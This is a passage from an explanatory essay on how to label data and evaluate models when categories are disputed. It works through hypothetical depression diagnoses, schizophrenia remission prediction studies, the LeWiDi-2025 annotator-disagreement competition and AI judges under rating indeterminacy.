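| Scores | Severity ratings | A score with a range | Longer assessments | Where the boundary lies |
| Outcomes | Follow-up data | The chance of relapse, for example | Time, and people who drop out | Whether the category is useful |
| Merged categories | Nothing new | A broader category | Lost detail | Whether neighbouring categories are distinct |
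| Abstention | A rule for when to withhold an answer | An answer, or a reason for not giving one | Work for people | Any, but it settles none |

### Labelling under several definitions

Political scientists give annotators rulebooks called codebooks. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) compares four of them, whose definitions of "protest" run from about 40 words to more than 700. One codebook excludes labour strikes and another includes them, so a news report about a strike can have a different correct label under each.

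Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, measured how much the choice of definition affects labels. They took 25 definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, and had three language models label the same texts under each definition. Swapping one definition for another changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Rewording a definition without changing its rules changed 1.4% to 22.2%. Swapping had a larger effect than rewording for every concept and every model, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.

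The 61% is misleading, though. It comes from one model's labels for fake news, where the texts were single sentences and some definitions depended on the news outlet behind them. Under most of the prompts, the model gave nearly every text the same label, so a new definition mainly changed which label that was. The protest and assassination texts deliberately included borderline cases, and labels for ordinary news would probably change less. The experiment also shows that definitions affect a model's labels, but not that the model applies them correctly.

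People respond to definitions too, but less strongly. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 Americans rate news articles for four types of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For "linguistic bias", the average rating was 3.8 among people told to look for slanted word choice and 3.0 among those told to look for demeaning labels. For political bias, the average differed by only 0.2 across the three definitions. Participants also reopened the definition of political bias much less often than that of linguistic bias, so they may have relied on their own idea of political bias.

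Two people using the same definition differed by 1.4 points on average, more than the largest shift between definitions. A project that uses several definitions therefore still needs several annotators for each. Wessel and colleagues also chose definitions of linguistic bias that pick out separate features of a text, so the definitions do not strictly conflict. If an article contains slanted words but no demeaning labels, a high rating under one definition and a low rating under another would both be right.

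Reporting a result under each definition shows which conclusions depend on the definition. Mamaev and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which Sambanis analysed the onset of civil wars under twelve definitions. Income and population predicted war under all of them, while the predictive power of terrain, oil and ethnic diversity varied. A reader who rejects one of the twelve definitions can still use the findings about income and population.

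The main drawback is the extra work. The same person can't easily label under two definitions, because comparing them may affect both answers, so Wessel and colleagues gave each participant only one definition per type of bias. Even with 354 people, most combinations of article and definition received a single rating. Högberg and colleagues accept that extra ground truths take more resources to build and test, but would weigh that against the consequences of overestimating how well a model works. Comparing definitions also can't help someone who doubts that the category exists, since every definition of depression, for example, assumes that depression exists.

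### One patient under two definitions of depression

Parallel labels take less work to produce when the definitions use the same facts, as two rules about symptoms would. Suppose a woman's record clearly describes low mood, insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration, all severe enough to disrupt her work. She says she has let everyone down, which may amount to excessive guilt. She still sings in a choir, so she probably hasn't lost interest in things. The record rules out the other three symptoms on the DSM checklist. A model gives guilt a probability of 0.8 and loss of interest 0.1, and for simplicity the two are independent.

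Rule A is the DSM checklist, which requires five symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Rule B, invented for this example, requires five symptoms, including both low mood and loss of interest. The woman has four definite symptoms, so she meets rule A if she has either of the uncertain ones. The probability of that is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. She meets rule B only if she has lost interest, which has a probability of 0.10. A model that gave the two rules equal weight would output 0.46.

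A clinician could then ask her about both symptoms. The table shows how the probabilities would change.

| What the clinician knows | Rule A | Rule B | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record alone | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Excessive guilt, but no loss of interest | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of interest, with or without guilt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is the most likely result, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The clinician would then know all of the patient's symptoms, but the blended figure would be 0.50. Someone who saw only that figure might order more tests, which could not help. With separate outputs, the clinician can see that the remaining doubt is about which rule to use (the part of the variance that lies between definitions).

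### Scores in place of categories

A model can also predict the severity of each symptom instead of a diagnosis. HiTOP uses dimensions throughout, and *The Future of DSM* (Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026), written by planners of the next edition, considers how to add them to the DSM's categories. With severity scores, nobody has to decide whether four symptoms or five make an illness, and patients just below and just above a diagnostic threshold get similar scores.

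A single predicted score can mislead when somebody later applies a cut-off. The woman's expected number of symptoms is 4 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 4.9, which is below five, but she has an 82% chance of meeting rule A. The model would need to output the probability of each possible score or, better, of each combination of symptoms, since rule B depends on which ones she has.

Scores also depend on definitions. Researchers often rate schizophrenia on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which covers 30 symptoms and has a minimum total of 30. If a patient's total falls from 90 to 70, the drop is 22% of the starting score. Many researchers first subtract the 30 points that everyone gets, which makes it a drop from 60 to 40, or 33%. A study that counts a 25% reduction as a response would classify this patient as a responder only if it subtracted the 30 points.

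Some scores are much easier to predict than others. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) trained models on 594 people with long-standing schizophrenia. The correlation between predicted and actual PANSS totals three months later was 0.68 in this group and 0.40 in people in their first episode of psychosis. For the percentage change in symptoms, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.20. The starting total was one of the strongest predictors of the later total, so part of the model's success probably comes from very ill people tending to stay ill. Clinicians choosing a treatment would usually care more about the change in symptoms.

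Adding symptom ratings into a total score assumes that they all measure one thing. A total therefore helps when researchers disagree about where depression begins, but when they disagree about whether it is one illness, they need a separate score for each symptom or dimension. Collecting these separate scores takes longer than recording a diagnosis, and raters can disagree about them too.

### Predicting outcomes

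Researchers who disagree about what schizophrenia is can still agree on whether a patient went back into hospital. If a model is trained to predict such outcomes, they can all check its predictions against what happened to patients.

Many psychiatric outcomes are less clear-cut than a hospital admission. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) pooled five schizophrenia drug trials and counted how many of 1,513 patients had improved after four weeks by each of three common definitions.

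| Patients | Symptoms down by at least 25% | Symptoms down by at least 50% | In remission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in a first episode | 82% | 37% | 47% |
| Chronically ill adults, second trial | 55% | 17% | 32% |
| Teenagers | 26% | 7% | 32% |
| All five trials | 54% | 20% | 34% |

The teenagers did as well as the chronically ill adults by one definition and less than half as well by another. Remission here means having no more than mild levels of eight core symptoms, so someone who starts close to that level can reach it without improving much. The original criteria also require six months at that level, which a four-week follow-up is too short to show.

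The contested category still determines who is in the data, because every patient entered these trials with a DSM diagnosis of schizophrenia. A model trained on the trial data can't show how people without that diagnosis would have responded, which is part of what researchers would need to know to redraw the category.

### Testing outcome models in new trials

Chekroud and colleagues used 217 facts about each patient, such as symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict remission. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

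| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients the model was trained on | 72% |
| Other patients in the same trial | 60% |
| Patients in a different trial | 54% |
| Patients in a fifth trial, after training on the other four | 54% |

Predictions beat chance in only three of the 20 pairings of one trial with another, and the pattern was the same under other definitions of improvement. Suppose 34 of 100 patients will go into remission, and a model correctly classifies 54% of them and 54% of the rest. It will predict remission for about 49 people, and about 38% of those (18 people) will reach it. That is hardly better than the 34% in the whole group.

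Chekroud and colleagues suggest several explanations. The diagnosis may cover patients who are too different from one another, the trials may not have recorded the right information, or the results may depend on how each trial was run. The first explanation would support critics of the category, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the others.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer another explanation, that 217 predictors were too many for so few patients. A model given many useless predictors will find some that match the outcome by chance. They pooled 18 trials, including the five that Chekroud and colleagues had used, and drew training and test patients at random from the pool so that differences between trials could not distort the result. With 33 predictors, the same type of model reached 58%. When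 they added 184 columns of random numbers, it fell to 54%, the figure Chekroud and colleagues had found.

This shows that useless predictors could have caused the failure, but whether they did is unclear because nobody knows how many of the original 217 were useless. Larger samples provide better evidence. After training on 4,384 patients, a combination of five models scored 63% on other patients from the pool and 68% on three trials not used in training. Those three trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made prediction easier. All the trials tested either risperidone or paliperidone.

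Coutts and colleagues made a harder comparison between two groups, one with an average age of 41 and a remission rate of 31%, the other with an average age of 26 and a remission rate of 68%. Models trained on either group predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of 64% to 66%. Their predicted probabilities were less reliable, with calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.18, above the paper's limit of 0.1 for good calibration. Performance also differed by sex, ethnicity and medication.

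Together, the two later studies give good reason to think that predictions for schizophrenia can carry over to new patients. But the predictions remain weak, and Hieronymus and colleagues call their results far from clinically useful. In the earlier group of 100, a model that correctly classified 68% of the patients who remitted and 68% of those who did not would be right in 52% of the cases where it predicted remission.

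Predicting remission is also different from predicting whether a drug will help. In the 18 pooled trials, 36% of patients on antipsychotics were in remission after about four weeks, compared with 31% of those on placebo. Many patients correctly predicted to reach remission would therefore have done so without the drug. To guide treatment, a model has to estimate how the same person would do with and without the drug, but researchers can observe only one of those outcomes.

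Follow-up is also expensive and incomplete. Of the 6,689 people who entered the 18 trials, 31% had no outcome data. If those who left were doing badly, a model trained on the rest will predict outcomes that are too good.

### Merging categories

When annotators or models keep confusing two categories, developers can combine them, which may raise the model's score. In *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, Barrett, Balme and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort satellite images of possible Martian landing sites for a European rover into 14 types of terrain, such as smooth ground, fractured bedrock and ripples of sand. The network scored 74% on all 14 types and 92% when they grouped similar ones.

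Högberg and colleagues describe these figures as the accuracies of two classifiers, the second trained on five broader classes. But the developers report that both come from the final run of one model and measure intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the model and the human labels assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

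Suppose people label 100 pixels "smooth" and 100 "textured", and the model confuses 20 of each with the other. For each class, the people and the model both assign the label to 80 pixels, and at least one of them assigns it to 120, so the score is 80/120 = 67%. If the developers merge the classes, the score rises to 100% without any change to the model, because confusing the two classes no longer counts as an error.

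Merging categories makes the question easier, and it suits cases where the distinction is doubtful and no decision depends on it. Barrett and colleagues say that many of the surface types shade into one another, so no classifier could separate them with complete reliability. A rover's planners may need to know where the sand ripples are but not how rough the bedrock looks.

Merging psychiatric labels could make a model look successful and still harm patients. A model that put schizophrenia and bipolar disorder into one category of "severe mental illness" would never confuse the two, but a clinician deciding whether to prescribe lithium needs to know which one a patient has. Merging also doesn't change the category's outer boundary, so people can still dispute who counts as ill at all.

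Developers should merge the model's outputs and keep the original labels, as the Mars team did. Another user can then group the labels differently, which is no longer possible with the mushroom dataset.

### Abstaining and disclosing a dispute

A model can decline to answer, usually by withholding any answer whose probability falls below a threshold, such as 0.8, and passing the case to a person. This works badly when the definition is disputed. A model trained only on rule A would give the woman with insomnia a probability of 0.82 and answer "depressed", with no sign that rule B gives a different result.

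Developers who have labels under both rules can model where the rules disagree. The woman has a 72% chance of meeting rule A alone, a 10% chance of meeting both rules and an 18% chance of meeting neither. A model could report that she probably meets rule A but not the stricter rule. If a record had no information about guilt or interest, it would be more useful to report that the clinician needs to ask about them. A single "uncertain" label would not distinguish these cases.

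Mamaev and colleagues gave their models an "indeterminate" label for texts that lack a fact the definition requires, such as the size of a crowd. The label covers only missing information. Even when a report of a strike contains every relevant fact, one codebook can count the strike as a protest while another does not.

Doubt about whether a category exists applies equally to every item. A warning that specialists question the category of major depression would apply to every patient, so it would not help a clinician distinguish between them, and people would soon stop reading it. It belongs in the model's documentation, and warnings on individual cases should be kept for those whose label depends on which definition is used. Someone still has to decide which rival definitions are serious enough to mention.

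Abstention also affects the people whose cases are left undecided. A comment waiting for a moderator is either visible or hidden in the meantime, and a patient without a diagnosis may go without treatment. If the model abstains on most of the hard cases, its accuracy on the rest will look impressive, but people will still have to decide the hard ones.

### Weighting rival definitions

A blended probability needs a weight for each definition. With equal weights the woman's figure is 0.46, but with 80% on rule A it is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.68. These weights can mean at least three things:

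- **How many people use the definition.** The result then predicts what a randomly chosen clinician would say.
- **How likely the definition is to be correct.** This makes sense if the rules are rival hypotheses about a real illness and at most one is right. It makes little sense if they are conventions for different purposes.
- **How much the definition should count in a decision.** This is a judgement about values, and a survey of clinicians cannot settle it.

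A figure of 0.68 looks the same under all three readings, so a developer who publishes a blend needs to state which reading applies. Equal weights are no more neutral than others, because they depend on how someone draws up the list of rules. If a developer adds a third rule that differs from rule A only in wording and gives each rule a third of the weight, the woman's probability rises from 0.46 to 0.58.

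Often nobody chooses the weights, which follow from which annotators a project hired. Wallach and colleagues want to separate the debate over what a concept means from the technical work of measuring it, so that policymakers, users and members of marginalised groups can take part in the debate. This would make the choice of definitions more open and let participants object to a definition before anyone had built a dataset on it. It would not turn their arguments into numbers or determine who prevails when they disagree.

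### When a decision needs one answer

Separate probabilities for each definition can still help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient or remove a comment from a website. People can agree on an action without agreeing on a definition, and the separate probabilities help to show when they can.

Suppose a clinic offers treatment when the probability of depression is above 0.5. If *w* is the weight on rule A, the woman's blended probability is 0.10 + 0.72*w*, which passes 0.5 when *w* is more than 0.56. Staff would therefore treat her only if they clearly favoured rule A. For a cheap and safe step, such as a second appointment, the clinic might act at 0.15, which requires a weight above only 0.07. Nearly all staff could then agree to see her again, even if they still disagreed about treatment.

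The calculation assumes that meeting either rule is an equally good reason for treatment, which may be false. The woman's concern is whether treatment would help her. If trials showed that people who meet rule A alone benefit as much as those who meet both rules, the clinic could treat her without settling whether she has depression. Outcome models are not yet good enough to predict the benefit for individual patients, but a trial could measure it for the group.

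A website has fewer options. The two rules for hateful comments conflict on the joke with a slur, so moderators could add a warning or limit how widely the comment spreads. If they have to either keep or delete it, the website must adopt one rule, which it can publish, and it can hear appeals. Labels under the rejected rule would still let the website estimate how many decisions a change of policy would affect. Mamaev and colleagues made a similar estimate for the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States. When they replaced its 2021 definition with the one from 2024, the share of texts that the three models labelled as protests fell by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

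## Measuring performance when there is no agreed right answer

A website that has adopted one rule for hateful comments can mark a model's answers right or wrong under that rule. Without an agreed rule, developers usually measure how closely a model's answers match its annotators' labels. They can do this in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two models scores better.

### Two models that swap places

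Suppose ten annotators have judged each of four comments, and two models have given each comment a probability of being hateful.

| Comment | Annotators who chose "hateful" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Model A matches the majority label on all four comments. Model B misses the third because its probability, 0.45, is below one half, but its probabilities are much closer to the votes than Model A's.

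| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 100% | 75% | A |
| Cross-entropy | 0.85 | 0.52 | B |
| Manhattan distance | 0.44 | 0.15 | B |
| Per-annotator error | 25% | 30% | A |

Cross-entropy here is the soft-label training loss, averaged over the four comments and used as a test score. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for every category. On the third comment, model A is off by 0.35 for "hateful" and 0.35 for "not hateful", so its distance is 0.70.

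Per-annotator error is the share of individual labels that a model predicts wrongly. Neither of these models distinguishes between annotators, so each predicts the same label for all ten. On the third comment, model A wrongly predicts the 40% of labels that are "not hateful", and model B wrongly predicts the other 60%.

### What each measure rewards

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes. Model A's prediction of 0.99 for the first comment gives a cross-entropy of 0.47, nearly all of it from the one annotator who disagreed. A model that output the exact vote shares would still score 0.50 on these four comments, but it would score 0 on unanimous comments. Cross-entropy may therefore be lower on one dataset than on another only because its annotators disagreed less.

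A perfect prediction always has a Manhattan distance of 0, which makes scores easier to read, but the measure can reward overconfidence. For example, three comments might look the same to a model, although 100%, 100% and 10% of annotators called them hateful. The model then has to give all three the same probability. Cross-entropy is lowest if it gives the average, 0.7, which has a mean Manhattan distance of 0.8. If it gives 1, the mean distance falls to 0.6, even though nine in ten annotators rejected the label for the third comment.

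Neither measure accounts for the order of the points on a rating scale. If every annotator rates a reply 2 out of 6 for sarcasm, a model that puts all its probability on 3 has the same Manhattan distance as one that puts it all on 6. Wasserstein distance measures how far the probability would have to move to match the votes, so it is 1 for the first prediction and 4 for the second.

A model can achieve lower per-annotator error if it is given information about who gave each label. In the earlier example of privacy and openness between partners, a model that gave everyone the same answer would be wrong for half the annotators, while a model given each person's group would be wrong for only 10%. Without that information, a model does best by predicting the majority label for everyone, however close the vote was. Model A therefore has the lowest per-annotator error, even though it hides the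 disagreement.

### Accuracy when the answer key is uncertain

Accuracy against a majority label can also make a model look more reliable than it is. For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 photographs of skin conditions, 95% of dermatologists favour the same diagnosis for each of 60 photographs, but split 55% to 45% between two diagnoses for each of the other 40. A model that always gives the more popular diagnosis scores 100%. If the developer instead treats each vote share as the probability that the diagnosis is correct, the model's expected accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 55% = 79%. Of the 21-point difference, 18 points come from the 40 photographs with close votes and three from the other 60.

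Scoring against the majority labels also exaggerates differences between models. A second model that gave the less popular diagnosis for the 40 disputed photographs would score 60%, but its expected accuracy would be 75%. Using expected accuracy would shrink the gap between the two models from 40 points to four.

Vote shares are a crude estimate of the chance that a diagnosis is right. A 55% majority among several hundred dermatologists is strong evidence if their mistakes are independent, but 95% agreement may mean little if they were all taught the same error. Small panels make the answer key even less certain. A developer who cannot tell which assumptions hold can report accuracy under several of them, which at least shows how much the result depends on the choice.

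### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi ("Learning with Disagreements") is a series of competitions for models that predict how annotators differ. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for one or more of four datasets.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Labels | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
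| Sarcasm | How sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
| Irony | Whether a reply on social media is ironic, in nine languages | Yes or no | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase | How close two questions are in meaning | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| Inference | Whether one sentence follows from another | Follows, contradicts or neither, with more than one allowed | 500 | 4 |

The competition had two tasks. In the soft-label task, a model had to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and in the perspectivist task, it had to predict the label each annotator gave. One item in the paraphrase data pairs the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" The four annotators rated the pair −1, −3, 5 and 4. A perfect soft label puts a quarter of the probability on each of those ratings, while a perfect perspectivist prediction also matches each rating to the annotator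 who gave it.

Earlier editions had used cross-entropy, but the organisers dropped it after Rizzi and colleagues found that it behaved in counterintuitive ways. The organisers instead used Manhattan distance for irony and inference and Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales. For individual labels, they measured the error rate on irony and inference. On the rating scales, they measured the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's, as a share of the scale's length.

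The table compares the overall winner, Opt-ICL, with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower scores are better. The organisers also ran a baseline of random answers, which did worse on every dataset in both tasks.

| Dataset | Soft labels: baseline | Opt-ICL | Best team | Individual labels: baseline | Opt-ICL | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
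| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

The biggest gains were on paraphrases, where the best team's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.8 points on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. On irony, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, only slightly better than the 31.6% from always giving the same answer, and no other team beat that baseline significantly. The organisers suspect that the irony data had too many annotators to model well. But teams improved on the baseline by much more on the sarcasm data, which had more annotators and fewer labels from each.

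The soft-label scores for irony are also harder to improve than they look. A Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that the predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. But each reply had only about five annotators. If 30% of the population would call a reply ironic, a model that predicted exactly 30% would still differ from the share of "ironic" votes among five randomly chosen people by 17 points on average.

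Opt-ICL started with a language model that had extra training on more than 40 datasets containing disagreement. The team trained it further on each competition dataset, then gave it as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. The runner-up did no extra training, but showed GPT-4o ten of an annotator's earlier labels and asked for the next one (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). The top three teams all made their soft labels by predicting every annotator's label and counting the results. The third-placed team, which used a smaller and older kind of model, had the best scores on the paraphrase and inference data, but those test sets had only 50 items each.

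Leonardelli and colleagues concluded that modelling annotators' behaviour also improves predictions of the overall distribution. Annotators' earlier labels helped Opt-ICL a great deal and their demographics hardly at all, which agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues' findings. Another team, however, improved its results by adding nationality and ethnicity. The organisers left open how best to score rating scales and how useful it is to model individuals. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people, for whom Orlikowski and colleagues found no advantage.

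A model can achieve a low per-annotator error by reproducing an annotator's mistake. Ignatev and colleagues noticed that one annotator in the paraphrase data rated most pairs of questions 0 unless they contradicted each other, even when the questions were unrelated. The other annotators gave unrelated pairs negative ratings. The language models learned to reproduce this annotator's pattern, which improved their scores in the competition. The annotator may have had a different idea of what a paraphrase is or may have misread the scale, but the models' scores would be the same either way.

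### When one annotator accepts two answers

Most annotation forms make people choose a single answer even when they think two would be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects tests of "AI judges", language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually choose a judge by checking how often it agrees with human ratings. The paper compares forced choice, in which annotators give one answer, with response sets, in which they mark every answer they consider reasonable.

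In their account, each annotator has a stable view, meaning the set of answers they would consistently accept when working carefully. Error can change this set, for instance when someone overlooks a possible reading. Forced choice then reduces whatever is left to one answer. In symbols,

O = F E θ*,

where θ* lists the share of annotators with each stable view, E gives the chances that error turns one set of answers into another, and F gives the chances that someone with a particular set will choose each answer in it. The result, O, is the distribution of recorded answers.

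Suppose annotators are asked whether a comment is toxic, and 35% accept only "yes", 35% accept only "no" and 30% accept either. A third of the last group overlook the reading on which the comment is toxic, so the shares become 35%, 45% and 20%. If those who still accept either answer must choose one and pick "yes" half the time, the recorded vote is 35% + 10% = 45% "yes". Collecting response sets, which include every answer an annotator accepts, would remove the forced choice but not the error. It would show 55% of annotators accepting "yes", although 65% accept it in their stable views.

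Forced choice loses information even if nobody makes a mistake. The three groups below produce identical votes.

| Group | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept either | Forced choice of those who accept either | Recorded "yes" votes | Annotators who accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | – | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 35% | 35% | 30% | "Yes" half the time | 50% | 65% |
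| 3 | 50% | 10% | 40% | Always "no" | 50% | 90% |

If a website hides any comment that at least 60% of people could reasonably call toxic, it should hide this one for groups 2 and 3 but not for group 1. The website cannot tell from the votes which group it has, even if it collects more votes of the same kind. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions cover every case, for example by adding a "maybe" option for annotators who find both answers reasonable.

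The missing information is β, the chance that someone who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes". In group 2, 50 of every 100 people chose "no", and 15 of those 50 accept either answer, so β is 0.3. The share who accept "yes" is therefore 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 65%. In group 3, β is 0.8.

Judges can differ from people in the same way. Suppose one judge gives the same response sets as group 2 but outputs "yes" whenever it has to choose between two acceptable answers. Its forced choices are 65% "yes", so it seems to disagree with the annotators, whose votes are 50% "yes". Another judge never accepts both answers and outputs "yes" half the time, which matches the votes. A developer who compares forced choices would pick the second judge, although the first better reproduces which answers people consider reasonable.

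### Experiments with AI judges

In the final version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice comparison performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

An earlier version with eight models gives more detail. On toxicity, forced-choice agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. But Mistral Small was the best at matching people's decisions about which comments to filter out, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse. The judges also varied widely in how they dealt with two acceptable answers, with estimates of β for the fluency of summaries ranging from 0.1 to 0.53.

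These results depend on assumed values of β for people, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices and the true human value was unknown. Guerdan and colleagues simulated human response sets using a range of values taken from the language models, with the same value for every item in a task. When β was low, up to about 0.2 or 0.3, using one version of KL divergence (a measure related to cross-entropy) to compare the full distributions of forced choices worked almost as well as using response sets. The experiments therefore show that forced choice can lead developers to choose a much worse judge, but not how often this happens in practice.

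The remedy may require little extra data. In the simulations, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for 100 items was enough to estimate how people choose a single answer, and to use that estimate to correct the remaining forced-choice data. Where response sets are unavailable, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing distributions instead of majority labels. They acknowledge that marking every reasonable answer may take annotators more effort.

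Response sets are most useful for contested categories when annotators know the rival definitions. Someone who understands both rules for hateful comments might accept both "hateful" and "not hateful" for the joke with a slur. But the same person might also accept both labels for the unclear insult, so the response set does not show whether the doubt comes from the rules or the text. A clinician who firmly believes in the DSM checklist will mark a single diagnosis, even if many colleagues dispute the checklist.

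### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A model can match annotators on any of these measures without applying the definition they used. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that agreement with human coders (annotators who label texts for social research) makes a language model reliable but does not make its labels valid. The model may rely on a feature of the text that merely tends to accompany the category.

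McCoy and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in an earlier generation of language models. The models had learned to judge that one sentence follows from another when they share most of their words. On sentence pairs chosen so that this rule gives the wrong answer, accuracy fell below 10%, far worse than guessing. An ordinary test set, in which the rule usually works, would not have exposed the problem.

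Shortcuts can also create false findings. Pita describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories designed by sociologists. For ten of the categories, the best model's errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. Its errors on low educational ambition, for example, differed so much between refugees and hosts that they could reverse the apparent relationship between refugee status and ambition. A model trained directly on the sociologists' labels had biased errors in only one category, so the task's difficulty does not explain the bias. The best language model also agreed rather poorly with the sociologists, with an average F1 score of 0.41, so this case illustrates the risk of biased errors more than the risk of trusting high agreement.

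Small changes to a prompt can show that a model is not applying a stable definition. In one study that Pita cites, a language model labelled comments as appeals to authority 96% more often than people did. After researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the model used that label 38% less often than people did. Labels for appeals to care varied much less across three studies. A developer who tested only one version of the prompt could not have known which labels were sensitive to such changes.

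Pita proposes a solution called grain calibration, which breaks a category into yes-or-no questions. For the moral value of care, a model would answer whether the text mentions suffering or vulnerability, whether a sentient being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a moral stance on it. The model would also quote the passage that supports each answer. An explicit formula, fitted to human labels, would then combine the answers. If nearly all the weight fell on the mention of suffering, researchers would know that the formula could misclassify a medical report as a moral appeal, even if it agreed with annotators on most texts.

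This would make a model's labels much easier to inspect, though Pita has so far outlined the method without showing that it works. The model could still take a shortcut in answering one of the smaller questions. Pita also accepts that a tool built on a mistaken theory would correctly measure the wrong thing.

### Evidence from outside the labels

To find out whether a model's labels capture more than its annotators' habits, researchers need evidence that did not come from those annotators. They might test convergent validity by comparing the labels with another measure of the same concept, or predictive validity by checking whether the labels predict an outcome that the concept should predict.

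Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early studies of AI judges relied mainly on the first kind of test, with human ratings as the other measure. This works only if the human ratings are themselves valid. One example is SummEval, a set of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. Of three later papers that used these ratings to check AI judges, only one gave the judge the original definition of fluency, and that paper also confused poor fluency with "disfluency", a speech disorder. Another gave no definition, and the third used its own. The papers also used different rating scales. A correlation between the judges' ratings and the human ratings is hard to interpret when they may not measure the same quality.

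The two measures also need to be independent, because a shared mistake can look like agreement on the truth. Suppose two raters are trying to measure a quality *T*, and each rating is *T* + *S* + *e*, where *S* is a misconception they share and *e* is each rater's own random error. If these parts are independent and have variances of 1, 4 and 5, the correlation between the two raters is (1 + 4)/10 = 0.5. Without the misconception, and with the variance of the random error raised to 9, the correlation between raters falls to 1/10 = 0.1, but each rater is just as accurate as before, with a correlation with *T* of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 in both cases.

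Something like this may have happened in a study of speed dating by Matz and colleagues, which Pita describes. ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of the dates and judged how attracted the people were to each other. The model's ratings correlated with the human ones at between 0.21 and 0.35, but both correlated only weakly, at about 0.12, with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. Exchanging contact details is an imperfect sign of attraction, since some people do it out of politeness. Even so, checking the ratings against it exposed a shared error that comparing the model with the raters could not have revealed.

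For a psychiatric label, the equivalent test is whether it predicts relapse or response to treatment better than clinicians' own diagnoses or a simple count of symptoms. The label must also not influence the outcome. If doctors see a model's diagnosis and admit more of the patients it flags, the diagnosis will predict hospital admission even if it is worthless. A trial that hides the model's output from the doctors avoids this problem.

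A depression score that predicted relapse would be useful even if it combined several illnesses. Comparing how well it predicts relapse in patients with different symptoms would help to show whether it combines them.

Researchers can't check the label "morally wrong" against a later outcome, but they can check whether a model labels cases consistently when only irrelevant details change. A model that labels reading a partner's messages as wrong on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday is unreliable under any theory of ethics, though consistent labels could still be wrong.
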